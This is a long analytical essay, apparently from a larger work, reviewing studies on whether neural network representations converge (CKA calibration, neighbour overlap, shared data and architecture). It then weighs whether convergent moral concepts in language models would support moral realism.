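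Width, the number of entries in each vector, partly explains why CKA can rate unrelated representations as similar. Suppose two models assign random vectors with *d* entries to the same *n* inputs. When *d* is very large, almost any two of these vectors are nearly at right angles. Each model's kernel then has large values on its diagonal, where an input is paired with itself, and values near zero everywhere else. CKA rates the two kernels as similar because they share this pattern.

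Gröger and colleagues proved that this chance level grows with the ratio *d*/*n*. For random vectors of equal width, it is roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024 inputs, vectors of 256 entries would score about 0.2 and vectors of 4,096 entries about 0.8. Real vectors vary along fewer independent directions than they have entries, so their chance level is lower. It still rises with width, as Gröger and colleagues confirmed by comparing pairs of vision models on the same 1,024 images.

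Neighbour overlap hardly has this problem, because its chance score depends only on *k* and the number of items. With *k* = 10 and *n* = 1,024, it is 10 / 1,023, or about 0.0098, at any width. RSA's chance score also stayed near zero in tests on random data.

Depth also inflates scores when researchers keep only the best match among all pairs of layers, as Huh and colleagues did. A 12-layer model and a 24-layer model have 288 pairs of layers, while two 40-layer models have 1,600. The highest of 1,600 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 288. This effect grows slowly, but deeper models also tend to be wider, which raises their chance scores further.

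### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues measure the chance level for each pair of models and correct for it. They first score the pair on correctly matched pictures and captions, searching for the layers that give the best score. Then they shuffle the captions and repeat the whole calculation, using the same shuffle at every layer. After hundreds of shuffles, they know what the two models would score if their representations were unrelated.

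They set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. If the true score *s* is below τ, the calibrated score is 0. Otherwise it is

(*s* − τ) / (1 − τ),

which keeps a perfect match at 1. To take an invented case, a pair of small models scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30, and a pair of large models scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50. The calibrated scores are 0.29 and 0.20. The larger models looked more alike, but only because their chance level was higher.

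Gröger and colleagues recalibrated the comparison between vision and language models, using 12 language models and 17 vision models, or 204 pairs. They then calculated how closely each measure followed the ability of the language model:

| Measure | Correlation with ability, raw | Correlation with ability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| CKA (linear) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard bias correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
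| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap. Vision and language models do share some overall structure, then, but most of the evidence that they share more of it as they improve has gone. (A correlation of 0.45 is weaker than 0.86, but it is not zero.)

A version of CKA that gives weight only to nearby items showed no alignment after calibration either. The models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how close those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They chose the name because Aristotle, Plato's student, discusses relations between things in his *Categories*.

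### Fifteen million candidates

Being one of an item's ten nearest neighbours means less in a small collection than in a large one. If a collection contains only one other picture of a car, that picture will probably be among the first one's nearest neighbours. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the original 1,024 items as queries but searched for their neighbours among a million Wikipedia pairs, and then among 15 million pairs collected from the web.

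The overlap between DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with *k* = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with *k* = 1. In a large collection, the vision model might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with a caption about the same make of car. Both matches are good, but they don't count as overlap because they are different items.

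A larger collection makes the test harder for any two models, so some decline was to be expected. But when Koepke and colleagues ran the same test on pairs of language models and pairs of vision models, the scores were still between 0.35 and 0.62. They also had a language model rewrite the captions of the million Wikipedia images at about 500 words each. The richer captions raised the overlap, but it still fell as the collection grew. The same pattern appeared with other pairs of models and in comparisons of text with video and with sound.

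A defender of the original hypothesis could point out that 0.008 is still far above chance, which is less than one in a million in a collection of 15 million. Koepke and colleagues accept this but reply that two identical representations would agree at every level of detail.

The overlap stayed stable only when *k* was set to 1% of the collection's size, which meant comparing lists of 150,000 neighbours in the largest collection. Koepke and colleagues use this result against the Aristotelian hypothesis. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are also about 1%, so in their view Gröger and colleagues never tested local structure. The neighbourhoods that survived calibration were broad categories, like the groups of animals and vehicles in the six-word example.

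Koepke and colleagues also checked whether more capable language models still overlap more with vision models. They compared 55 language models with DINOv2, including newer ones that beat the strongest model of the 2024 study on at least one benchmark. The old trend partly held when they measured ability by commonsense sentence completion or by prediction of Wikipedia text. It failed on four tests of science questions, general knowledge, arithmetic and logic, where the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' overlap worse than guessing the newer models' average would have.

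I expect the way a model encodes a photograph's caption to be less related to its skill at logic than to its skill at prediction, so the failure on reasoning tests is not very damaging by itself.

Koepke and colleagues also held the vision side fixed, which may limit how far the overlap can rise. They found the same levelling-off with all four sizes of DINOv2, but nobody has yet scaled up both sides together.

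To see what kind of structure vision and language models share, Koepke and colleagues wrote a long description for each photograph in ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories. They used the agreement between vision models as a ceiling. Agreement between vision and language models reached 83 to 92% of that ceiling in CKA, but only 51 to 58% in RSA. When the researchers reduced each model's vectors to the three directions along which the vectors vary most, the RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75. With every direction restored, it fell to 0.55, while CKA barely changed. RSA barely fell for pairs of vision models or pairs of language models, so the extra directions hold real structure that vision and language models arrange differently.

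One of their results fits this account less well. Within single ImageNet categories, where the distinctions are finest, RSA reached 77 to 85% of the vision ceiling, well above the percentage for the whole collection. The mismatch therefore can't lie only in the fine detail within categories.

### Relations or distances

Unlike neighbour overlap, CKA covers the whole collection and depends on how similar items are, not just on which are closest. Either difference could explain why the trend in CKA disappeared. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the two with a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores distances.

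A minimum spanning tree is the network of links that connects a set of items with the shortest total length, and for *n* items it has *n* − 1 links. You et al. built one tree for each model and counted the links that each pair of models had in common. Across the same 204 pairs of models, this score generally rose with model size, even after calibration, and its correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968.

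They then gave less credit for a shared link when its length differed between the models. The credit is exp(−|log *r*| / τ), where *r* is the ratio of the two lengths, each scaled to its own model's typical distances, and τ (not the calibration threshold here) sets the strictness. A link that is 10% longer in one model than in the other keeps about 91% of its credit at τ = 1, 39% at τ = 0.1 and almost nothing at τ = 0.01. At these settings, average neighbour overlap fell to 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value, and tree overlap fell by almost the same amounts. A stricter rule is bound to lower the scores, so the more informative result is that their rise with model size also flattened, for both neighbours and trees. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on relations, both local and global, and much less on distances.

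The global half of that conclusion is weak. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plato to Aristotle* that a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. In their comparison of vision and language models, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that both trees shared. Tree overlap is therefore mostly neighbour overlap with *k* = 1. The remaining links matched more often than chance in nearly all model pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they match more often in larger models.

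Shi and colleagues also question the calibration of CKA. CKA's chance level differs between layers, so when one calibrates the best score over all layers, the threshold tends to follow the layer with the highest chance level, which may not be the layer where the models really match. In the LLaMA family, calibration turned a rising trend with size (a correlation of 0.68) into a falling one (−0.85), but in the Pythia family it left the trend almost unchanged. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, calibrated CKA rose with size in all four families they tested, though two of the families included only three sizes of model, too few to establish a trend. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

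Huh and colleagues cut off extreme values in the vectors before comparing them, and later studies did the same. When Shi and colleagues left out that step and compared middle layers in the BLOOMZ family, the trends with model size reversed for both measures, from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap and from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA. Calibration does not prevent such choices from changing the result.

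Shi and colleagues explain the conflict between the earlier studies by ranking the tests from strict to lenient. Two models that match on every distance also match on the order of the distances, and therefore on every item's neighbours, but models can share neighbours without matching on distances. Huh and colleagues' derivation predicts a match on the strictest test, while their evidence comes from one of the most lenient. On this account, the collapse that Koepke and colleagues reported is at least partly due to a change in the test, because a query's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection. But alignment between vision models fell much less under the same change, so this account does not explain the gap between vision and language.

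Vision and language models differ in which pairs of items they place further apart. A low CKA score alone doesn't show this, because CKA would also fall if both models ranked all distances in the same order but stretched them differently. Shi and colleagues tested for such stretching in 136 pairs of vision and language models by fitting the best order-preserving curve between their distances. The curve explained at most about 0.1% more of the mismatch than a straight line did.

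### Why neighbours might agree when distances do not

In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Kiril Bangachev, Guy Bresler and Yury Polyanskiy explain why models might agree on which objects are close together but not on the distances between them. They suppose that each object has a small set of attributes. A fire engine, for example, is red, large and a vehicle. A model represents an object by adding up one direction for each attribute, scaled by its own weights, plus some noise. Two objects that share many attributes end up close together in any good model, but how close depends on the weights, which vary with the model's design and training.

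To test whether attributes are what the models have in common, Bangachev and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a vector down into a few active features. These features often matched better across models than the original vectors did, which is consistent with the hypothesis.

On their account, a wider model can also keep its attribute directions closer to right angles, so they interfere less with one another and the model's similarities reflect the shared attributes more faithfully. Some of the extra similarity between wide models could therefore be real. But shuffling the captions destroys real correspondence, so a real gain should remain after calibration against shuffled captions. In Gröger and colleagues' tests, calibration removed most of the rise in CKA.

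Bangachev and colleagues also found that language models and text embedding models agree more about common words than about rare ones. The noise appeared to shrink with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word 100 times rarer would have about ten times as much noise.

### How much of the original hypothesis is left

Gröger and colleagues say that their Aristotelian hypothesis refines the Platonic one rather than refuting it. Models that converged on the same overall geometry would also converge on the same neighbourhoods, so the Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one. Both hypotheses predict shared neighbourhoods, so evidence of them can't by itself establish the Platonic hypothesis, which is the stronger claim. Brbić told EPFL that the original authors' response to the work was "very constructive".

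Huh and colleagues anticipated part of the criticism. They argued that CKA is too strict, and they expected agreement to remain incomplete when pictures and captions carry different information. Koepke and colleagues did find that longer descriptions raised agreement, but the gains stopped at between 100 and 250 words, with agreement still well below the level that two vision models reach. Missing information in short captions therefore explains only part of the gap.

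Shi and colleagues' theoretical work gives a reason to doubt another possible defence, that the hypothesis concerns where models are heading and today's models are still far from that point. They studied an idealised setting close to the one in Huh and colleagues' derivation, where two learners used different contrastive objectives. With enough data, both learners put all distances in the same order, but the distances themselves never matched. In a simulation, the learners needed about 17 billion examples to agree reliably on the order of distances among just eight items. In real image networks trained with the two objectives, even the neighbours differed. An identical kernel thus seems to require similar objectives as well as a shared world.

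### Similarity scores for moral concepts

Most comparisons of moral concepts involve only language models, so the gap between vision and language does not directly apply to them. Koepke and colleagues found that language models given the same captions agree closely, with RSA between 0.94 and 0.98 for the ordering of items within ImageNet categories. High similarity between two language models on moral sentences would therefore be notable only if it exceeded their similarity on other sentences.

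The size of the test set matters just as much. Suppose researchers compare two models on 480 sentences, 80 for each of the six moral foundations, and each vector has 2,048 entries, as in the small OLMo-2 model. If the vectors were random, CKA would be about 2,048 / (480 + 2,048), or 0.81. An uncalibrated CKA of 0.8 on such a set could therefore be almost no evidence that the models are similar, though the chance level for real models would be lower.

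Calibrated neighbour overlap can also mislead here. Suppose both models group the 480 sentences by foundation but arrange them at random within each group. With *k* = 10, each sentence's neighbours in each model are then a random 10 of the 79 others in its group, so the expected overlap is 10/79, or about 0.13. That is six times the chance level of 0.02 and close to what Koepke and colleagues measured between pictures and captions in the original collection. It would pass a test based on shuffling all the sentences, even though the models share only the grouping by foundation.

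The remedy is to shuffle sentences only within each foundation, which preserves the agreement due to topic and tests for agreement beyond it. Gröger and colleagues say that grouped data require such restricted shuffles. Moral test sets are often grouped in other ways too, for example when several sentences come from one template.

Comparing angles between concept directions is a stricter test, because it depends on how far apart the concepts are. Six foundations give only 15 angles, so one or two angles can change the result. Word frequency could also affect the result. "Wrong" and "unfair" are common words, while "perfidy" and "sacrilege" are rare, so models may differ more over betrayal and sanctity simply because they had fewer examples to learn from. A fair comparison would match moral and non-moral words for frequency.

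Coarse agreement is also least informative where moral questions are hardest. Two models might both place texts about euthanasia among texts about killing and medicine, and so agree on most of those texts' hundred nearest neighbours. But one might place euthanasia closest to murder and the other closest to pain relief. Only comparing the very nearest neighbours, or the order of distances within the topic, would reveal the difference.

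## The case that shared data, tasks and architecture produce the convergence

Shuffling captions shows whether two models match more closely than chance would predict, but not why. Huh and colleagues attribute the match to the world that produced the training data. A more mundane explanation is that the models have nearly the same design and learned from much of the same text for the same task.

Language models largely share their data, tasks and architecture. *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) points out that GPT, Llama and PaLM all learned from Wikipedia, collections of books and Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. Nearly all language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, and nearly all are transformers, networks in which a mechanism called attention sets how much each piece of text draws on the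 others. Agreement between two language models might therefore add no evidence for what they agree on, just as a second newspaper printing the same agency report adds no evidence that the report is true.

### Controlling what two networks share

In their dataset-splitting experiments, Li and colleagues trained pairs of small networks on the same categories and varied the share of training examples the two had in common from none to all. CKA rose steadily with this overlap for image classifiers and small language models. It also rose, with a few exceptions, for variational autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it.

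In their task-splitting experiments, they varied which categories each network learned. Changing the categories also changes the pictures, so they built a separate dataset in which every picture contains a coloured shape and a digit. Both networks saw the same pictures, and only the labels differed. At the lowest overlap, one network named the shape and the other named the digit, while at the highest, both named the shape, the digit and the colour. CKA rose with the overlap in labels, so shared tasks make networks more alike even when their data stay the same.

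Li and colleagues compared the causes by calculating the mutual information between overlap and CKA, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The mutual information was 0.360 for data overlap, 0.566 for task overlap and 0.747 when both increased together.

I would not put much weight on that ranking. Mutual information can be high even if CKA barely changes, as long as the change is predictable. It also doesn't distinguish a fall from a rise. In two image datasets, CKA on familiar categories fell as the networks shared more categories, and those results count toward the 0.747. Li and colleagues attribute the falls to vectors spreading over a wider range, but CKA ignores overall scale. A more likely cause may be that fewer shared categories left fewer test pictures, which raises CKA by chance.

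The main trends are more secure because both networks in a pair always had the same design, so differences in width cannot explain why CKA rose with data overlap. But this also means the experiments cannot test the effect of architecture. They show that overlap adds similarity, but not that overlap accounts for all of the similarity, because even networks with no pictures in common learned from the same kind of picture.

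### Agreement where models fail

If models agree because each has captured something about the world, they should agree most on problems they can solve. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested this on 16 language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. They sorted 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions by how many of 14 core models answered correctly. The results also held in the two largest models, which served as a check on scale.

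The models were more alike on problems that most of them failed. The average CKA between models was 0.897 on the 201 hardest problems, which at most four models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 easiest, which at least ten solved. Mathematics reversed the pattern, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones, and common sense showed almost no difference. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways. They proposed this after the fact, but it fits Huh and colleagues' argument that demanding tasks leave fewer workable representations.

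For the other subjects, they offer attention as the explanation. Models spread their attention more evenly over the text of harder problems, and an even average of a text is much the same in any model. The evidence for this is a moderate correlation (about −0.43) between how evenly a model spreads its attention and how many models solve the problem.

All these CKA scores are uncalibrated, and they come from wide vectors and few problems. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* showed that chance CKA is highest under those conditions. The table compares each score with the approximate CKA of random vectors, *d*/(*n* + *d*), using vectors of 2,048 entries, about the width of the smaller models here.

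| Comparison | Problems | CKA | CKA of random vectors | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems | 201 | 0.897 | 0.91 | 0.645 |
| Easy problems | 224 | 0.830 | 0.90 | 0.584 |
| Untrained models | 800 | 0.864 | 0.72 | 0.592 |
| Trained models | 800 | 0.612 | 0.72 | 0.435 |

The chance level for real vectors is lower than the table suggests, but a CKA of 0.9 on 200 problems is still weak evidence of similarity by itself. The trained models scored 0.612 on all 800 problems but more than 0.8 on groups of about 200. The choice of layers may explain some of that difference, but so would a chance level that rises as the number of problems falls.

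The gap between hard and easy problems holds up better. The hard group is slightly smaller, which raises the CKA expected by chance, but under the same approximation this could account for at most 0.03 of the 0.067 gap. Usama and Chang also tested four models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. In that test the easy group was smaller (100 problems against 173) but still had the lower CKA (0.827 against 0.962). Neighbour overlap, which would be no more than about 0.05 by chance for groups of this size, is also higher for hard problems. However, vectors for hard problems might spread over more directions, which would raise their chance CKA. Re-pairing the problems at random would have tested that.

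Usama and Chang also divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. CKA averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models share a way of encoding a question but not a way of reaching an answer. Both averages use the same number of problems, so sample size can't explain the gap. However, their layer-by-layer comparison gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274, so the result may depend heavily on where they divided the layers.

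### Networks that have learned nothing

The comparison with untrained models seems the most damaging to the Platonic hypothesis. CKA was 0.864 between models with random weights but only 0.612 between trained models. Usama and Chang infer that much of the similarity comes from architecture and that training makes models less similar. Neighbour overlap was also higher for untrained models, at 0.592 against 0.435. Unrelated models would score about 0.01, so chance cannot explain the whole result.

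But a network with random weights still passes on information about its input. If two word problems share most of their words, any network that roughly averages its input will give them similar vectors. Some of the agreement between untrained networks therefore comes from the 800 texts, not from the architecture.

This baseline also compares untrained networks only with each other. Architecture explains the similarity of trained models only if they keep the structure they started with, and training might instead replace that structure with a different shared one. A better test would compare untrained networks with trained ones.

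Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on 162 vision models in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They broke each model's kernel for 22,248 photographs of objects into 50 dimensions, each grouping photographs by a shared property, such as showing animals or having a certain colour. They scored how well each dimension matched its counterpart in every other model, correcting for chance. Untrained networks scored close to the minimum against the trained models, although they shared some structure with one another. In vision, at least, the structure that trained models share is mostly absent before training.

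Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, reached a similar result by comparing directions. They tested whether the direction from one item to another, such as from "cat" to "dog", is the same in two models once a single rotation aligns the models' spaces. They fitted the rotation on 10,000 items and tested it on others. Across 25 vision models and 19 language models, the directions matched well after training, but the match was close to zero in untrained networks.

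It is unclear why untrained networks look so alike in one study and so different in the other. Shang and colleagues rescaled the vectors so that every direction counted equally, whereas CKA mostly reflects the few directions in which the vectors vary most. The two studies also used different texts. Running both measures on the same untrained networks would help explain the discrepancy. A baseline from untrained networks is informative only for the measure that produced it. For example, Shang and colleagues also compared the offset between two models on different inputs. This measure gave high scores even for untrained networks, because it largely reflects the difference between the models' average vectors.

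### Near the training data and far from it

The separate effects of data and architecture are easier to see in chemistry. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Sathya Edamadaka, Soojung Yang and colleagues compared 59 models, first on materials similar to the training data of most of the materials models, and then on large molecules very different from that training data.

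On the familiar materials, strong models agreed and weak ones diverged, each in its own way. The training dataset mattered more than the architecture. For example, eSEN models trained on one dataset were closer to models of a different architecture trained on the same dataset than to eSEN models trained on another.

On the unfamiliar molecules, the models agreed less about close neighbours, but their overall arrangements became more alike. Nearly all the models performed poorly and encoded almost the same limited information, and they now grouped by architecture instead of dataset. Agreement far from the training data therefore arose partly because the models missed the same information. Usama and Chang's hard problems may be a similar case.

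Both results fit the rival explanation, since similarity depends on data in one setting and on architecture in the other. But they don't explain why models converge as they get better at predicting a material's energy. Shared physics might explain this pattern, but shared data alone would not.

For language models, it is less clear whether data or architecture matters more. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, among four models, architectural family predicted alignment better than training organisation or data source did. Words on the same topic clustered reliably in three of the models, but synonyms with little surface resemblance did so in only one. That suggests the models' alignment mostly reflects which words appear together, not what they mean. However, models of the same family also tend to share data and training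 methods, and four models are too few to separate these influences.

### Choices that researchers share

Huh and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that models also converge because AI researchers often aim to reproduce human reasoning and performance, and favour designs that run well on existing chips. There might be other possible kinds of intelligence that nobody has tried to build.

Mahner and colleagues looked for design choices that might explain how much a vision model has in common with other models. Among 64 models trained to classify the same images, architecture made no significant difference. Seven versions of CLIP, each trained on a different web-scale collection of images, had more similar scores on this measure than seven randomly chosen models would. Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice accounts for the shared dimensions.

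Their score is not well suited to ruling out the rival explanation, though, because it measures how much a model has in common with all the others on average. Two groups of models could have the same average even if each model matched its own group much better than the other group. Different collections of web images also contain much the same kinds of picture.

Mahner and colleagues found that the training task affected how much a network had in common with other models. They compared networks with the same design and images, each trained on a different visual task. Networks trained to recognise objects or scenes scored highest, and the one trained to remove noise from images scored lowest. All of them scored well below the typical model in the full set. In a separate test, further training to match human judgments of similarity raised the scores of eight out of nine models.

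Models with more widely shared dimensions also better predicted human judgments and the activity of cells in monkeys' visual cortex. Evolution and machine learning may both have found the distinctions that matter most in the visual world, or people may build and keep the models that process images as people do. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that the set of models they studied favours those suited to tasks humans find useful, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

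### Agreement without copied text

Copied text cannot fully explain the convergence, because it also occurs to some extent between vision models and language models. Shang and colleagues found a directional match of 0.306 between the language model Llama and the vision model DINO, which was trained without captions. The match was almost the same, at 0.311, between Llama and CLIP, which was trained with captions. Edamadaka and colleagues likewise found that models given molecules as strings of characters align with models given the positions of atoms.

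This reply rebuts the claim that copying explains everything, but much of the agreement between language models could still come from copying. When Shang and colleagues compared concepts such as "dog" and "cat", the average match was 0.91 between language models, 0.73 between vision models and 0.49 between a language model and a vision model. Copied text cannot explain the 0.49, but it might help explain why language models score so much higher with each other. We can't use the difference to measure copying, because two language models also receive the same kind of information, while a language model and a vision model do not.

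Images and text can share a human influence even without any copying. People photograph and write about weddings far more often than drains. Two models could both learn that pattern, which reflects people's interests as well as the world. Shang and colleagues accept that most of their language models learned from overlapping web data, and they regard separating the effects of shared data from those of a shared world as an open question.

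### What a clean test needs

The effects of shared data are hard to separate from those of a shared world because models learn about the world through data. Two web texts may agree because they independently describe the same event or because one copied the other. Researchers can remove identical documents from two training sets, but paraphrases will remain. If they also remove every text about the same events, they lose the independent accounts along with the copies.

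Asking how much of the similarity is due to data and how much to the world therefore makes little sense. It is more useful to look at cases where the data misrepresent the world, such as false beliefs that many people repeat. Models should agree on the popular error if they copy their sources, and on the truth if they track the world. In Usama and Chang's study, models were more alike on the misconception questions that most of them got wrong than on those most got right, with a CKA gap of 0.084. This fits copying, but the groups were small and the scores uncalibrated.

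An artificial world allows much more control. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, built one from the locations of 5,075 real cities. Park gave small transformers only code numbers for the cities and the answers to geometric questions, such as how far apart two cities are or what angle three cities form, and never the coordinates. Park trained models on different sets of questions and compared how they represented the cities.

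Models trained on a single type of question answered accurately but arranged the cities very differently from one another. Models trained on two or three types were much more alike, with CKA levelling off at about 0.85 in the later layers. This held even when two models had no type of question in common, so that their training examples were different but their answers depended on the same map. The number of cities stayed the same, so a smaller test set cannot explain the rise in CKA.

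Park's result supports Huh and colleagues' claim that having to perform more tasks pushes models toward a common representation. It also shows that the tasks need not overlap, which Li and colleagues' experiments could not establish. But Park used the same architecture throughout, and notes that a full test of the Platonic hypothesis would have to vary the architecture too.

Another useful control would shuffle the cities' locations for one of the models while keeping the code numbers, questions and format the same. If the two models still matched, their agreement would have to come from the format or the architecture. If the match disappeared, the map would be the best explanation. Combining this control with different architectures and calibrated scores would come close to separating these explanations.

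Such a test is much harder to design for moral concepts. Researchers could train models on the writings of societies that had little contact with one another, which would reduce copying, but the writers would still share human psychology. Moral concepts also have no equivalent of the city coordinates that researchers could shuffle.

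## The case that converging moral concepts would be evidence of moral facts

Suppose researchers did train very different models on separate bodies of writing, corrected the scores for chance, and found that the models still arranged moral concepts alike. A moral realist could then argue as follows:

1. Learners that differ in design, data and training tasks arrive at the same arrangement of moral concepts.
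2. Agreement among such different learners would be a remarkable coincidence if nothing explained it.
3. The best explanation is that there are moral facts and that all the learners have picked them up.
4. So there are probably moral facts.

We reason this way about ordinary things. If two explorers who have never met return with matching maps of a coastline, we conclude that the coastline exists, unless we learn that both copied an older map. Whether language models are similarly independent is a separate question, but even if they are, premise 3 needs a defence.

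### Comparing likelihoods

It isn't enough that moral facts would explain the convergence. If C is convergence and R is moral realism, C supports R only if P(C | R) is greater than P(C | not-R), meaning that convergence is more probable if realism is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds of R after finding C = odds of R before × P(C | R) / P(C | not-R).

Suppose someone thinks moral realism is 25% likely to be true, and that convergence is 80% likely if it is. They also think convergence would be 60% likely without moral facts, perhaps because everyone who writes about morality has a human psychology. Finding convergence then raises their probability of realism only to about 31%. If they thought convergence would be just 10% likely without moral facts, the same finding would raise it to about 73%. So the dispute is mostly about how likely convergence would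 be without moral facts.

Both likelihoods are averages over several views. "Realism is false" covers error theory, expressivism and constructivism, for example. A Kantian constructivist such as Korsgaard thinks correct reasoning leads any rational agent to the same principles, and so may expect convergence as confidently as any realist. Convergence could therefore count against some anti-realist views without favouring realism over constructivism.

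### Convergent realism in science

Huh and colleagues compare their hypothesis to "convergent realism", the view that science converges on the truth, and cite Hilary Putnam and W. H. Newton-Smith among the sources of that view. Putnam argued for realism on the grounds that it is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". If there were no electrons, it would be astonishing that theories about electrons predict so much so well.

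Unlike Putnam's argument, which starts from success, the moral argument starts from agreement. Scientists can test a theory of electrons by its predictions, but it is much less clear what would count as success for moral concepts. Language models predict text well, which by Putnam's reasoning is evidence that they have captured something real about the text and whatever shaped it. Moral facts may or may not be among the things that shaped it.

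Even in science, it is controversial to infer from a theory's success that it is true. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, examined the claims that mature scientific theories are approximately true, that their central terms refer to real things, and that this best explains their success. Laudan argued that a theory can succeed even if its central terms refer to nothing, and can fail even if they refer to real things. In the 1830s and 1840s, physicists explained light as waves in an invisible medium, the aether. Fresnel's version of the theory predicted a bright spot at the centre of the shadow of a round disc, and experiments confirmed it, but the aether does not exist. Laudan lists a dozen such cases, including phlogiston in chemistry and the caloric theory of heat. As an example of the reverse, atoms exist, but atomic theory did so badly in the eighteenth century that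 most chemists gave it up.

Laudan also complained that realists had not defined "approximately true" clearly enough to show that approximately true theories would succeed. But the aether is a more troubling precedent for moral realists. James Clerk Maxwell considered it better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy. If capable physicists could agree on a concept and use it to make successful predictions even though it referred to nothing, then learners could likewise agree on a concept of wrongness that refers to nothing, as an error theorist would expect.

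One reply, suggested by Hardin and Rosenberg (1982) in *In Defense of Convergent Realism*, is that "aether" referred to the electromagnetic field, which has the effects that physicists had attributed to the aether. This may make reference too easy. Aristotle's "natural place" would then refer to gravity, since both are supposed to explain why stones fall. A moral version would let "wrongness" refer to whatever causes people to condemn acts. That could be the suffering the acts cause, an answer some naturalists would welcome, but it could also be the threat the acts pose to powerful people.

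John Worrall offered a different reply in 1989. He argued that because Fresnel's equations for reflected and refracted light survived in Maxwell's later theory, scientists had been right about the structure but wrong about what had it. This fits the Platonic hypothesis, since a kernel records only structure, but it helps the moral realist less. An error theorist can accept that our moral concepts have a stable structure, with betrayal close to dishonesty and far from generosity, and still deny that anything is morally wrong.

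### Convergence guided by how things are

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams contrasted science with ethics by asking what would best explain the end of disagreement in each. Scientists might converge on an answer because it represents how things are. Williams allowed that people might one day converge in their ethical outlook too, but thought it would be a mistake to explain this by saying that they got there because of the facts. He could grant premise 1 of the argument above and would still reject premise 3.

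Williams meant facts that belong to an "absolute conception" of the world, one that any competent investigators could reach, however different from us they were. This conception does not include greenness, because only creatures with suitable eyes would have the concept, though we can still know that grass is green. The conception should also help explain how we reached it, as evolutionary biology and neuroscience help explain how creatures like us can do physics.

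Language models are poor candidates for the very different investigators Williams had in mind. They learn from human descriptions, so they would agree about green as readily as about mass. To meet Williams's standard, a realist would need learners that don't start from the human point of view, and would also need to explain how moral facts affected what they learned.

Putnam, by then a critic of this kind of realism, thought the standard misguided. In the lecture *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*, he pointed out that "supply" and "demand" cannot be defined in the language of physics, yet there are laws of economics. A realist can build on this. If two isolated markets arrive at similar prices, supply and demand may well explain why. Moral facts might likewise explain why moral concepts converge, even if physics cannot define them. The realist must still show that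 they do, and has much weaker evidence than economists have about prices.

### Which realists expect convergence

Realism by itself does not firmly predict convergence. Some realists describe a process that would lead people to the moral facts, and the argument from AI models is only as strong as the similarity between that process and training.

"How to Be a Moral Realist" (Richard Boyd, 1988) defends a form of realism that fits the argument well. Boyd compares goodness to a biological species, whose members share a cluster of features that tend to occur together because of underlying mechanisms. Human goods such as friendship, health and cooperation also tend to support one another, and Boyd identifies moral goodness with this cluster and the mechanisms that sustain it. People learn about goodness partly through social experiments. For example, they could not have known much about the benefits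 of democracy before anyone tried it. Since people write about what helps and harms them, a model could learn the cluster from text much as it learns about species. Convergence on the cluster would then be evidence of a real pattern in human life, though a critic could accept the pattern and deny that it is what "good" means.

Peter Railton also gives moral facts a causal role. In "Moral Realism" (1986), he roughly identifies what is morally right with what people would rationally approve of if they were fully informed and counted everyone's interests equally. When a society ignores some people's interests, those people have reason to resist, and their discontent puts pressure on its norms. Over time, this could push different societies in a similar direction. Railton regards the mechanism as imperfect, since oppressed groups may be too weak to resist. The mechanism also acts on societies,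 so models would get its results indirectly, from the writing of people who had lived through the conflicts.

Michael Smith argues in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that convergence is part of what moral claims mean. On this view, an act is right, roughly, if we would all want it done if we were fully rational. If fully rational people's desires would not converge, no act would be right in this sense. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* (Hassan 2019) reconstructs another of Smith's arguments, which draws on history. According to this argument, moral debate has tended to produce agreement, so rational and informed people will probably resolve their remaining disagreements too, and mind-independent moral facts best explain this convergence. Hassan objects that views can converge for reasons unrelated to rational argument. If a conqueror imposes one religion on several peoples, their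 morals may become more alike without anyone learning a moral fact. A realist therefore needs evidence about how the agreement came about.

Smith's theory is also hard to test with kernels because it concerns what rational agents want. Two models could encode cruelty identically but be disposed to do completely different things about it.

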